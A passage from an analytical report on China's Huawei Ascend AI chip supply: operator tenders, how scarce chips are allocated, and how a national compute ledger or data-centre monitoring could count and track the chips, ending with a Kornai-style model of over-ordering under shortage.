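China Mobile's September 2026 purchase is the best documented. 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) reproduces parts of the notices. On 29 September the operator invited bids for supernodes with a total of 20,480 accelerator cards, plus 448 network switches and 82 storage systems. A month later it named five server makers as prospective winners: Huakun Zhenyu (6,144 cards), Powerleader (5,120), Huaqi (4,096), Baixin (3,072) and Shenzhou Kuntai (2,048). The delivery period was 30 days and the expected total was 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan.

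Outsiders can check some of this, because several winners belong to listed companies that must announce large contracts. Shenzhou Kuntai's parent reported a bid of 11.666 billion yuan before tax and the same 2,048 cards, according to TMTPost's *神州数码：控股子公司中标中国移动新一代人工智能超节点设备集中采购项目*. Huaqi's parent, the surveillance-camera maker Dahua, announced an award of about 2.63 billion yuan. The two announcements closely match, since Huaqi's fifth of the total is 2.64 billion yuan after adding 13 per cent value-added tax.

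The notices give less detail about the chips. 智东西 describes the winners as partners in domestic computing and names no chip model. Two of them, Huakun Zhenyu and Powerleader, also appear in 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026), which identifies an earlier China Mobile purchase as Ascend. The September batch cost about 570,000 yuan per card before tax, including servers, switches and storage. Over two earlier rounds, China Mobile bought more than 10,000 cards for 3.35 billion yuan, or at most 335,000 yuan each. Given the higher price and the project title's reference to a "new generation" of supernodes, the newer machines probably contain 950-series chips, though rising prices could explain part of the difference.

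Public information about where the chips go is also patchy. The tender for 3,840 cards that C114's *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (2026) reported in July combines an expansion of the operator's computing centre in Hohhot with a supplementary central purchase. Smaller public tenders can be more specific. One for a computing platform in Shenzhen, described in UDN's *拒絕進口！華為數據備份設備 進廣東中移動採購大單*, barred imports of all core products and listed the price of a single Huawei storage system as 44.6 million yuan.

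Both operators put out much larger tenders in November. 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026) says that China Telecom capped its purchase at 25.788 billion yuan including tax, with a contract running to the end of 2027. The state-run Global Times' *GT Voice* adds that it covers an estimated 5,248 servers and allows for up to five suppliers. The number of cards has to be inferred. China Mobile's summer purchase had eight cards in each computing node, and the same ratio would give China Telecom

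5,248 × 8 ≈ 42,000 cards

at no more than about 614,000 yuan each. China Mobile's September price with tax is about 644,000 yuan, so eight cards per server is at least plausible. That still leaves the brand open. Alibaba, for instance, has a supernode based on its own chips, and some of China Telecom's cards may not be Ascends at all.

| Purchase | Notice | Size | Value in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
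| China Mobile, supplementary | July 2026 | 3,840 cards | Part of 3.35 billion over two rounds |
| China Mobile, first batch | 29 September 2026 | 20,480 cards | 11.67 billion before tax |
| China Telecom | 16 November 2026 | 5,248 servers | Up to 25.79 billion with tax |
| China Mobile, second batch | 20 November 2026 | 52,160 cards | About 30 billion (estimate) |

Press reports disagree on the value of China Mobile's purchases. CFi.CN's *昇腾超节点放量加速 国产算力从备选变必选* (2026) gives about 30 billion yuan for both batches, or 72,600 cards. A week earlier, CFi.CN's *超节点招标密集落地 行业放量拐点确立* (2026) gave the same figure for the 52,160 cards of the second batch alone. The earlier report is almost certainly right. At the first batch's price per card, the second batch would cost 29.7 billion yuan and the two together 41.4 billion. East Money's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026) also puts the latest tenders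 from China Mobile and China Telecom at more than 55 billion yuan in total. Subtracting China Telecom's cap leaves roughly 30 billion for China Mobile's second batch.

Global Times cites tenders like these to argue that China's AI build-out is "far from opaque". That is mostly fair for the operators, since anyone can learn roughly how many cards they are buying, at what price and from which server makers, often months before the machines are running. But the article also disputes claims of chip smuggling, and the tenders are poor evidence on that because nobody would buy smuggled chips through a public notice. Private firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek have not put their large Ascend orders through public tenders, and outsiders know about those orders mainly from unnamed sources.

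The operators seem to set the quantities themselves. Caixin's *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采 运营商加码智算投资* (2026) describes the tenders as a way to secure equipment ahead of construction, which any large company might do during a shortage. China Mobile plans to invest about 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027. The state owns the operators and could tell them to buy more, but no public document ties the 72,640 cards to an instruction from a ministry.

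The 30-day delivery period is harder to interpret, because some private buyers of Ascend chips wait about a year. It could mean that state-owned operators get chips before private buyers do. It could also mean that the server makers already had chips in stock, or that the 30 days begin only when China Mobile requests each delivery under a contract that extends into 2027.

### Huawei's queue

Huawei has to choose among customers because it cannot supply them all. According to Huxiu, its chairman Xu said this autumn that the company had no plans for a full expansion abroad for now, and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more.

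The mix of customers for Ascend chips has changed. Most state-owned enterprises had adopted earlier chips such as the 910C, while large private firms still preferred Nvidia because of its software, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片昇騰 950PR 與 CUDA 相容性更高 字節、阿里捧場*. The 950PR works better with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the private firms became more interested. After DeepSeek released its V4 model, adapted to run on Ascend chips, in April 2026, ByteDance (the developer of TikTok), Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about new orders, as did firms that rent out processors, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

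One customer's order can take up a large share of Huawei's supply. UDN's *DeepSeek傳採購16萬顆華為昇騰950DT 劍指AI推理算力* relays Bloomberg's account of DeepSeek's order for at least 160,000 950DTs, planned for Inner Mongolia. That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Bloomberg's sources said the order could take more than a year to complete because Huawei had to balance it against other customers' needs. They also said DeepSeek meant to use the chips for inference rather than training.

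DeepSeek may get an even larger share of the next chip, the 960DT. Freedom Bunker, relaying a report by the technology news site The Information, says that Huawei plans to give DeepSeek most of the supply when the chip launches. In return, DeepSeek has been helping to design it, with Huawei engineers stationed at DeepSeek's offices for an extended period. This account is second-hand, and the share could easily change because the chip is not yet on sale.

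If true, it suggests a commercial bargain. DeepSeek publishes software that makes Ascend chips easier for everyone to use, so Huawei has good reason to supply it first. A ministry trying to strengthen Chinese AI might also have picked DeepSeek, so the choice of customer doesn't show who made the decision. But the reported terms, design work in exchange for chips, would serve Huawei's own interests.

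Customers with less to offer have to wait. 聯合新聞網 reports that some companies that switched to Ascend in October and November 2026 have delivery dates in the second half of 2027. Huawei's own cloud business competes with these customers for chips.

Huawei's order book should show which customer ordered which model, when Huawei promised it and when it left the warehouse. SMIC would have none of this information. The order book doesn't show the final buyer when Huawei sells through a server maker, as it does in China Mobile's purchases. To trace those purchases, officials would need the server makers' sales records or China Mobile's contracts.

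### Prices

Prices have risen across the range. The price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September, according to another Reuters report in The Standard. The increases for the 950PR and 950DT were larger. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent in two months, and MetaX and another small designer, Iluvatar CoreX, raised theirs by similar amounts.

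Prices are higher partly because Chinese chipmakers buy much of their HBM on the grey market, where it typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Whatever the cause, higher prices push out customers who can't afford them, but not enough customers to end the shortage. Some buyers still have to wait a year, so price alone does not decide who gets the chips.

A rough calculation suggests that many buyers would pay more. Pravda.ru works out from DeepSeek's published results that a 950DT answering users' queries could earn about 118 yuan an hour at market rates. At that rate a 250,000-yuan card would earn back its price in

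250,000 ÷ 118 ≈ 2,100 hours, or about 88 days

of continuous work. This leaves out electricity, the rest of the machine and idle time, and it assumes that a typical buyer could match DeepSeek's carefully tuned software. Even at the operators' price of 644,000 yuan for a card with its share of the system, though, the payback time is under eight months. Huawei appears to be charging less than the market would bear, and this is what leaves it room to choose among customers.

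Smaller chipmakers are making similar choices. According to one of Reuters' sources, Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors and diverted some it had set aside for its own use. The source described no state involvement. Huawei is still ByteDance's largest domestic supplier, ahead of Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, so even a complete record of Ascend orders would omit some of ByteDance's Chinese chips.

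### How concentrated and how state-linked the buyers are

The ranking of Ascend 950 buyers in Pravda.ru lists China Mobile as the largest, with contracts worth 47 billion yuan, and puts the top three (China Mobile, ByteDance and China Telecom) at 112.8 billion combined. China Mobile's two tender batches total 41.4 billion yuan before tax, or 46.8 billion with it. Whoever made the list probably used the tender notices and counted the second batch before China Mobile had chosen its suppliers.

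The other two entries must add up to 65.8 billion yuan. If China Telecom's is its tender cap of 25.8 billion, ByteDance's is 40 billion and the state-linked share of the top three is

(47 + 25.8) ÷ 112.8 ≈ 65 per cent

ByteDance ranks between the two operators, so its contracts must be worth between 32.9 and 47 billion yuan, which puts the state-linked share between 58 and 71 per cent. These limits don't depend on the cap.

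At the quoted price of 250,000 yuan per card, DeepSeek's order of 160,000 950DTs would cost 40 billion yuan, which is too much for its fourth place in the ranking. Either DeepSeek gets a large discount or the ranking includes only part of its order. If the full 40 billion yuan is added, the state-linked share of the four buyers' total falls to about 48 per cent.

Counting chips gives a lower figure. The operators' recent tenders cover about 115,000 cards, if all of them are Ascends and China Telecom's servers hold eight each. ByteDance's number is unknown and depends heavily on what it is buying. Forty billion yuan would pay for about 62,000 cards in complete supernodes at China Mobile's price, or 500,000 separate 950PR cards at 80,000 yuan. The operators' share of the four buyers' chips is then

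115,000 ÷ (115,000 + 160,000 + 62,000) ≈ 34 per cent

or

115,000 ÷ (115,000 + 160,000 + 500,000) ≈ 15 per cent

The same uncertainty affects estimates of how concentrated supply is among a few buyers. The four buyers' orders equal 22 to 52 per cent of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects for 2026. Their real share of supply is probably lower, because many of the chips they ordered will arrive in 2027, when Huawei will be making more.

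These figures also leave out many smaller state-linked buyers. The state broadcaster CCTV and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank have both bought supernodes, and China Broadnet, another state-owned operator, has budgeted 720 million yuan for them, according to CFi.CN. Counting older chips would also raise the state's share. China Telecom's chairman Ke Ruiwen said in December that it had six domestic clusters of around 10,000 cards each and had trained a model on one built from 910Cs, as ITHome's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* reports. The state-linked share of new Ascend orders is probably between 15 and 65 per cent, which suggests that private firms are getting a substantial part of the supply.

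### Whether this is state rationing

Public evidence suggests that Huawei decides how many finished chips each buyer gets, in a market where the state favours domestic suppliers and state-owned companies are among the largest customers. The intervention at SMIC comes close to state rationing, but the recipients there are chip designers, and the reported instruction was only to favour one of them.

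This distinction may be too sharp, because Huawei could follow official priorities without formal instructions. It depends on Beijing for access to SMIC's production capacity and may already know which customers the government would like it to serve. The large orders from ByteDance and DeepSeek don't rule this out, since officials may want those firms to have chips too.

Deliveries in 2027 should provide better evidence. If China Mobile receives its cards within 30 days of asking while private firms that ordered earlier are still waiting, state ownership probably helps buyers get chips sooner. If DeepSeek gets most of the 960DTs while the operators wait, Huawei is more likely allocating chips according to its commercial interests.

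## What a ledger built from chip deliveries would record and miss

Huawei's delivery records are the obvious place to start a compute ledger, because Huawei decides who gets each finished Ascend chip. An official with access to them could work out roughly how much Ascend capacity China has and who bought it, but not who was renting a machine or whether it was training a model, answering queries or sitting idle. As far as public documents show, Chinese ministries don't collect these records. They count capacity after data centres have installed it.

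### The basic sum

For each chip model, the ledger is a stock account:

holdings at year end = holdings at the start + deliveries − exports − retirements

Multiplying each model's holdings by its H100-equivalent and adding up the results gives total capacity. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output of 910Cs at 610,000 by the end of 2025, and its estimate for all Ascends made in 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents. So at the end of 2026 China would hold at most

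610,000 × 0.79 + 880,000 ≈ 1.36 million H100-equivalents

of these chips, before exports and retirements. The sum leaves out models older than the 910C. It also treats every chip made as delivered, although some 950DTs finished in December will still be in a warehouse at New Year.

Exports are probably small for now, since Huawei has no plans for a full expansion abroad. Retirements are harder to track, because a seller has no particular reason to learn that a customer has scrapped a chip. The error also accumulates, because each year's count starts from the previous year's total. If owners scrap 5 per cent of their chips each year and nobody records it, then after four years the ledger overstates the number left from a batch by about 23 per cent.

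A ledger of individual holders also needs to track chips that change hands inside China. A second-hand sale doesn't change the national total, but it makes the buyer's and seller's entries wrong. Warranty replacements cause a smaller problem. If Huawei replaces a failed card and the ledger counts the new one as an ordinary delivery, the customer appears to own one card too many.

The figures for this account sit with different organisations.

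| Figure | Who has it | Does a ministry collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | SMIC | No public evidence, though officials have reportedly intervened in how SMIC divides its output |
| HBM stacks | CXMT and XMC for Chinese memory, traders and buyers for the rest | No public evidence |
| Finished packages | Packaging firms, and Huawei when it tests them | No public evidence |
| Deliveries | Huawei, server makers and buyers | No public evidence, apart from what state buyers publish in tenders |
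| Exports | Huawei, and customs for declared goods | Probably, but nobody publishes a count of Ascends |
| Retirements | Owners | Indirectly at most, when a data centre updates its entry |
| Installed capacity | Data centres | Yes |

Officials may still have obtained some of these figures privately.

### What ministries collect from data centres

The installation count is much better documented. In January 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) passed on an order from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) to take stock of computing capacity. Companies had a week to register each computing centre larger than 100 standard racks in the ministry's online system. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. If an accelerator and its share of the server and network draw one to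 two kilowatts, a centre could hold between 125 and 250 accelerators without registering, but a single 384-chip supernode would exceed the threshold. The notice does not list the details that centres had to supply, so it leaves open whether they had to name their chips.

In Xiamen, a port city in the south-east, they do have to. The city's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) is a technical specification for the data that computing centres send to a municipal platform every day. It has fields for:

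- each accelerator card, with an ID, brand, model, rated speed and the server it sits in
- each customer's name, industry and social credit code, which is the number that identifies a Chinese organisation
- how much capacity each customer rents, split into domestic and Nvidia chips
- how busy each customer's processors, memory and network were, hour by hour

The sample entries are Huawei cards. A second feed covers rental contracts and includes a list of codes for the application. A platform that received all of this would hold far more information about who uses the chips than Huawei's sales department does. The specification doesn't establish which centres have to report or how many do, and other cities may require less data.

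Two national bodies collect data of this kind. MIIT has the China Computing Platform, and the National Data Administration, a newer agency that oversees data policy, has a trial platform for a national computing network. In April 2026, People's Daily Online's *China to advance forward-looking research in space computing power technologies* (2026) reported that an MIIT official had described full automated monitoring as a next step. By September, Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) reported that the ministry's platform was connected to those of 31 provinces and had achieved unified national monitoring. Xinhua also acknowledged that unclear totals and slow monitoring had been problems. Five months is a short time to fix both, and the announcement came from a conference that promotes the industry, so monitoring may still vary a good deal between provinces.

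The platform is also a marketplace, with more than 10,000 registered companies and over 2,000 computing products. A firm that built a cluster for its own models has less reason to appear on it than one with capacity to rent out, and some of the rules may not apply to it. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for connecting computing resources, aims to assign identifiers to "public" computing by 2026. In Xiamen, the resource type in every report is fixed as "public". If "public" means capacity offered to outside customers, DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia could fall outside these schemes, although it would be far too large for a stock-taking like Shanghai's to miss.

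### Where to count

A ministry could count Ascend chips at several stages before installation. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 gives a rough idea of what a count at each stage would include. Half of those chips are 950PRs, which Epoch AI assumes have no HBM.

| Counting point | Ascends it would catch | Share of chips | Share of H100-equivalents | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
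| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 16% | 14% | 950PRs and every chip with foreign memory |
| All HBM | 750,000 | 50% | 57% | 950PRs |
| SMIC dies | 1.07 million or more | At least 71% | At least 61% | 910Cs with dies from TSMC |
| Finished packages | 1.5 million | 100% | 100% | Who receives the chips |
| Deliveries | Almost 1.5 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Unsold stock, and possibly chips Huawei keeps |

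Counting Chinese HBM is the worst option because it would capture only 240,000 of the 750,000 Ascends that contain HBM, or 32 per cent. Memory is the scarcest part of a 950DT, so Huawei looks for other sources, which a count at CXMT and XMC would miss, even though a part in short supply seems easy to count. Counting all HBM would be better if anyone could do it, but that would require records from traders who sell restricted goods.

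SMIC's figures are more useful, with two complications. The first is the dies Huawei stockpiled from TSMC. The lower limit of 1.07 million assumes that all of the 950s contain SMIC dies and none of the 910Cs do, and the true figure could be anywhere from there to 1.5 million. The second is that dies still have to be made into accelerators. An official would have to estimate how many dies work, divide by two, subtract failed packages and then guess how many finished dies are still waiting for memory. With 143 dies per wafer and one packaging failure in five, 1,000 wafers would become about 33,000 950s at 58 per cent yield, but 17,000 at 30 per cent. SMIC could supply its yield, but someone who had only the number of wafers would be out by a factor of two.

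Counting chips at final testing avoids these problems. Each package that passes counts once, wherever its parts came from, and Huawei has to test a chip before it can sell it. The count would also separate a 950PR from a 950DT, which a count of dies can't do because both contain the same dies. But it wouldn't record where each chip goes.

A ledger built from deliveries would record where chips went and miss very few of them, provided it counted internal transfers to Huawei Cloud, which Huawei wouldn't invoice in the ordinary way. In 2025 Huawei had reserved about 100,000 910Cs mainly for its cloud business and 200,000 for customers, so a ledger of outside sales alone would have missed a third of them.

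The shares in the table depend on an uncertain estimate and will change. The stockpile of Korean memory is running out, so a count of SMIC dies should become more complete in 2027 if no new source of foreign dies appears. A count of Chinese HBM could become more or less complete.

### Customers who bring their own memory

The Information reported that Huawei has asked some customers to find HBM themselves. Stan (2026) relays this report in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*, but had not verified it. If the report is right, Huawei may not buy the HBM used in some Ascend chips.

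A count of finished packages would still be reliable if customers supplied their own memory, because Huawei, or a packaging firm working for it, still has to join that memory to Huawei's dies and test the result. It would also have to track whose memory went into which batch, which might link each chip more closely to its buyer than before.

Estimates based on memory would do worse. Huawei's purchase records would understate the HBM in its products, because some stacks would appear only in the records of an internet company or a broker, if anywhere. Outsiders can't correct for this from the specifications, because Huawei has named its memory HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 without explaining who makes it or where, as The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports.

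Estimates based on Huawei's revenue would also be too low when customers supply the memory. Suppose memory is 40 per cent of a card's price and Huawei sells 100,000 cards at 250,000 yuan each, earning 25 billion yuan. If customers supply the memory, Huawei earns 15 billion yuan for the same number of cards, and an analyst who divides by the usual price counts only 60,000. The 40 per cent is an assumption, but The Standard's sources describe memory as a large share of the production cost.

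Chips would be harder to count if Huawei sold bare processor dies and let customers arrange the packaging. Those chips could skip Huawei's final test, which would leave SMIC's die count as the best one available. Stan reports no such sales, and they would be a strange choice for Huawei, which would be giving up the step where it can check quality.

### Buyers and users

A delivery record identifies the company using the chips if that company buys and runs its own cluster, as with DeepSeek's order. But several of the largest recipients of Ascends rent out computing capacity, and for that capacity the record shows the provider rather than the customer using it.

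Huawei is one of them, and its cloud business began selling access to a 1,024-card Ascend 950 cluster in China on 30 September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The cluster is rated at 1 EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second) at FP8, and Huawei advertises it for training large models from start to finish. A tenant who ran four such clusters together at 40 per cent utilisation would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 70 days. The delivery ledger would record only four transfers from Huawei to its own cloud business.

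China Mobile and China Telecom also sell computing to customers, and their recent tenders cover around 115,000 cards. Some of these cards will run the operators' own models, but the number isn't listed in the tenders and won't be in the server makers' delivery notes.

A cluster in Shantou, on the coast of Guangdong province, separates the roles even further. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Huawei supplied the technology and that Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry operates the machines at a China Telecom landing station for undersea cables. Customers abroad send in data, the 950DTs process it in China, and the results go back out. The stock account records zero exports because no chip has left the country, even though foreigners use the computing power. The project cost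 1 billion yuan, which would buy about 1,550 accelerators at the operators' price per card, so the effect on any national total is tiny so far. Huawei Cloud planned to open its own 950 service to foreign markets on 30 November.

Asking landlords for their tenants' names, as Xiamen does, could fix the landlord problem, but only for one layer of renting. If a tenant resells the capacity, the platform has only the reseller's name and would need a further report from the reseller to get closer to the user.

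### Chips held and chips used

Even a perfect list of users would not show how much computation they do. Some of China's AI capacity has stood partly idle, although good numbers are hard to find. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, November 2025) reported that the load on AI computing centres varied widely, and singled out centres built by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to deliver more value. The academy, a research institute under MIIT, gave no percentage. The report also predates the 2026 rush for Ascends, and some of the spare capacity may since have found customers.

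Official statistics allow a crude estimate for all data centres. Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026) cites the National Energy Administration for electricity use of 170 billion kilowatt-hours, apparently for 2025. That is an average draw of 19.4 gigawatts. At the end of the year China had 13.73 million standard racks, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and its largest facilities used 1.34 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers. So

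19.4 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 14.5 gigawatts reached the machines

13.73 million × 2.5 kilowatts ≈ 34.3 gigawatts of rack capacity

and the average load was about 42 per cent. This doesn't mean that 58 per cent of the country's AI chips were idle. Most of these racks probably hold ordinary servers, some opened late in the year, and operators keep a margin for busy hours. Smaller facilities waste more electricity on cooling, which would push the figure lower. But it is a reminder that installed capacity and work done can differ by a factor of two or more without anyone hiding anything.

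"Utilisation" can also mean different things in the same document. Under the Xiamen specification, a centre's overall usage rate is the share of its capacity that it has rented out. If it has 100 PFLOPS and customers rent 50, the rate is 50 per cent, even if those customers run nothing. The hourly figures for each customer come closer to actual work. In the specification's sample data, one company rents 100 PFLOPS and keeps its processors 85 per cent busy. If it did so all day, it would perform at most

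100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.85 × 86,400 ≈ 7.3 × 10²¹ operations a day

and would need about three years and nine months to reach 10²⁵. It is an upper limit because a processor can be busy while it waits for data, and so do much less arithmetic than its rating suggests. Still, a ministry with these numbers could rule out most tenants as trainers of very large models. No delivery record would let it do that for rented machines.

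Telling training from inference is harder, though cluster size helps a little. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology estimates that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end cards, while running one, or training a small one, takes a centre of perhaps a hundred PFLOPS. China had 42 clusters of that scale in 2025, so an official looking for the biggest training runs could start with a fairly short list. DeepSeek's site would be near the top of that list, but DeepSeek reportedly wants its 160,000 chips for inference. Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well as inference, so DeepSeek could later switch to training without ordering more chips.

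Patterns of use might better distinguish training from inference. Training tends to keep many processors busy around the clock, with heavy network traffic between them, while inference rises and falls with the number of people asking questions. The hourly processor and network data that Xiamen specifies could show some of this difference, but the specification doesn't describe such an analysis, and an average for one customer would combine several jobs running at once.

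### What Huawei can see after a sale

Huawei might be able to fill some of these gaps, because it has several sources of information about chips it has delivered. Some of these sources are better documented than others.

Huawei operates the machines in its own cloud. To bill customers, it must know which account rented how many cards and for how long, and it could also measure how busy the cards were. It tracks deployments well enough to announce that customers have installed more than 1,000 supernodes. That figure implies that Huawei has a list of large systems and the customer for each, though the list may not be current.

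Huawei's engineers sometimes work inside a customer's operation, where they can see how the chips are used. When DeepSeek, one of Huawei's most important customers, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent a team to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run. It went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. A delivery ledger would have credited DeepSeek with training capacity it couldn't use in practice. Huawei learns about such problems through a handful of close relationships, and it probably doesn't know as much about how a bank uses its two supernodes.

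Anything about the chips beyond their delivery is conjecture. Customers who return broken cards show that they still have the machine, and a high failure rate might suggest heavy use. Customers who download new versions of CANN, Huawei's programming software for Ascend, show that someone is maintaining the machine. But Huawei has published the source code of many parts of CANN, so a capable customer can modify and run them without much contact with the company. Ascend systems could in principle report their location and workload to Huawei automatically, but there is no public evidence that they do. A bank or a rival cloud company would also have good reason to block such messages if it found them.

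Officials would also have to get the information from Huawei. The company could quickly hand over a customer list, but notes from its engineers stationed at DeepSeek would be harder to get, because customers who expected those notes to reach a ministry might stop letting the engineers in.

### How the ledger scores

The table uses the four tests set out at the beginning to rate a ledger of Ascend deliveries and the data-centre records that ministries already collect. The ratings for the ledger assume that Huawei shares its records in full.

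| Test | Ascend deliveries | Data-centre records |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Very good for Ascends, poor for all AI chips | Fair, across all brands |
| Resolution | Fair: model, number and buyer | Good in Xiamen, uncertain elsewhere |
| Timeliness | Good | Between a day and a year behind |
| Checkability | Fair for officials, poor for outsiders | Fair at best |

Huawei accounts for 28 per cent of recent shipments, so a ledger of its deliveries would miss the rest. Data-centre records cover more. Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration's platform was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS (1,450 EFLOPS) of AI capacity in late August. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) gives that figure as the national total at the end of June. The platform therefore covered about 66 per cent of the June total, or nearer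 61 per cent of the late-August total if capacity kept growing at the pace of the first half.

That percentage compares a monitored figure at 16-bit precision with a national total reported without a number format. An H100 is rated twice as fast at FP8 as at 16 bits, so if the total includes some chips at their FP8 ratings, it is too high and the platform covers more than 66 per cent. Xiamen's form also leaves the format unspecified. Centres must enter each card's rated speed, using the highest value if the rating is a range.

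A government can monitor computing capacity without being able to direct work to it. At the end of 2025, the National Data Administration could schedule jobs on 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7 per cent of the national total.

A count of compute goes out of date quickly when the stock is growing this fast. National capacity rose 177 per cent in the year to June 2026. At that rate, a list three months old contains only 78 per cent of today's capacity and a list a year old contains 36 per cent, so an annual count like Shanghai's is badly out of date well before the next one. MIIT published its June total on 20 July, by which time it would have been about 5 per cent too low. Huawei's delivery records could be current to the day, but they would overstate the capacity in use, because they would include chips that customers had received and not yet switched on. For an order like DeepSeek's, which may take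 more than a year to fill and is for a purpose-built site, the difference could be tens of thousands of chips at a time.

A delivery ledger could help most as a check on what data centres report. If Huawei had shipped 50,000 cards to centres in a province and the centres reported 40,000, an official would know to ask about the rest. Matching individual chips would require both sets of records to use the same serial number. Xiamen's platform gives every card an ID, but the sample IDs look like database keys that each centre generates for itself, and the specification doesn't ask for the manufacturer's number. A card that moved from Xiamen to Shantou would disappear from one list and appear on another as new.

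Published totals already allow a rough comparison between chip deliveries and reported capacity. China's AI capacity grew by about 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, according to the two agencies' figures for December and June. Suppliers shipped about 2.04 million accelerators in the same period. Huawei's 572,000 would account for at least 286 EFLOPS if each was at least as powerful as a 950. That leaves at most 309 EFLOPS for the other 1.47 million, or about a fifth of an H100 each. Many of those may have been small inference chips or not yet installed at the end of June, or data centres may have reported less capacity than they had. An official with delivery records by model could find out which explanation is right, but the published totals are too coarse for anyone else to do so.

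The organisations that monitor compute may not be independent of those they monitor. In February 2026 MIIT invited applications to build regional centres that will register computing resources and monitor how they run. The centres' operators generally need a telecom licence, according to etnet's *工信部：建設國家算力互聯互通節點，構建國家算力體系* (2026). That makes the state telecom companies natural candidates, but they own large numbers of accelerators themselves.

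Electricity meters offer a check that doesn't depend on chip records, but national totals are too coarse to reveal unrecorded chips. At one to two kilowatts each, 100,000 unrecorded Ascends running all year would use 0.9 to 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours, about 1 per cent or less of what computing centres consumed in 2025. That many chips would be obvious at a single site. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would draw 160 to 320 megawatts, and the grid company in Inner Mongolia would know within hours if half of them were off.

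## How shortage distorts what buyers and suppliers report

To count Ascend chips, officials would need figures from Huawei and its customers, and a shortage gives both reasons to misreport. Buyers who expect to get only part of what they ask for can ask for more than they need, stockpile chips and sell the surplus. Suppliers with production targets can overstate their output. If enough of them do this, the records that rationing produces will be unreliable.

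### The theory from planned economies

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied this problem in the Soviet bloc. *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (Kornai, 1979) traced socialist shortages of materials, labour, housing and consumer goods to common causes that keep reproducing them, and he developed the argument in his book *Economics of Shortage* (1980). A firm trying to produce more can run out of inputs, customers or money. Kornai argued that a capitalist firm usually runs out of customers first, while a socialist firm runs out of inputs. Because the state covers the socialist firm's losses, which he called a soft budget constraint, the firm has little reason to limit its purchases. It buys what it can and keeps large stocks in case the next delivery fails. This makes inputs scarcer for other buyers, who then have more reason to hoard.

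A computing centre funded by a local government may have a soft budget, meaning the government will cover its overspending, but ByteDance spends its own money. Still, Huawei appears to charge less than buyers would be willing to pay, so even a firm that watches its costs would like more chips than it gets.

Soviet planners tried to match supply and use by drawing up a material balance for each important good:

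opening stock + output + imports = use by industry + consumption + exports + closing stock

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, depended on factories and ministries for many of its figures. *Material Balances*, an encyclopedia entry by the economist Susan Linz, says that managers knew their output targets would be high, so they ordered more inputs than they needed and reported less capacity than they had. When a good ran short, planners cut supplies to low-priority sectors rather than raise its price, which would have made over-ordering more expensive.

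Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, found this kind of bargaining in files from the 1930s. In April 1937, one metalworks asked for its pig-iron target to be lowered by 90 tons, citing an accident at one blast furnace and reduced capacity at another. The administration in charge of metals granted some such requests and refused others. Officials in Moscow would have had trouble telling whether the accident was real, though it may well have been.

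### Three buyers and 150 chips

Suppose that buyers A, B and C each need 100 chips and the seller has only 150, which it divides in proportion to their requests:

chips received = 150 × own request ÷ total requests

If all three ask for 100, each gets 50. If A asks for 400 instead, it gets 150 × 400 ÷ 600 = 100, which is everything it needs, while B and C get 25 each. They then have good reason to raise their requests too.

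| Requests by A, B and C | Total requested | Deliveries to A, B and C | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 50, 50, 50 | 150 |
| 400, 100, 100 | 600 | 100, 25, 25 | 150 |
| 400, 400, 400 | 1,200 | 50, 50, 50 | 150 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 3,000 | 50, 50, 50 | 150 |

A buyer gets all 100 chips by requesting twice as many as the other two combined. The three buyers can't all do this at once, so their requests keep rising until something other than the allocation rule limits them. In the last row, the order book shows a shortfall of 2,850 chips, but the true shortfall is 150. An official who relied on the order book to decide how many memory factories to subsidise would fund far too many.

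An ordering fee would put a limit on this. Suppose each chip is worth 100,000 yuan more to a buyer than its price, and the seller keeps 10,000 yuan for every chip requested, delivered or not. If each buyer weighs the extra chips against the extra fees, and expects the others to do the same, each asks for

150 × 2/9 × (100,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 333 chips

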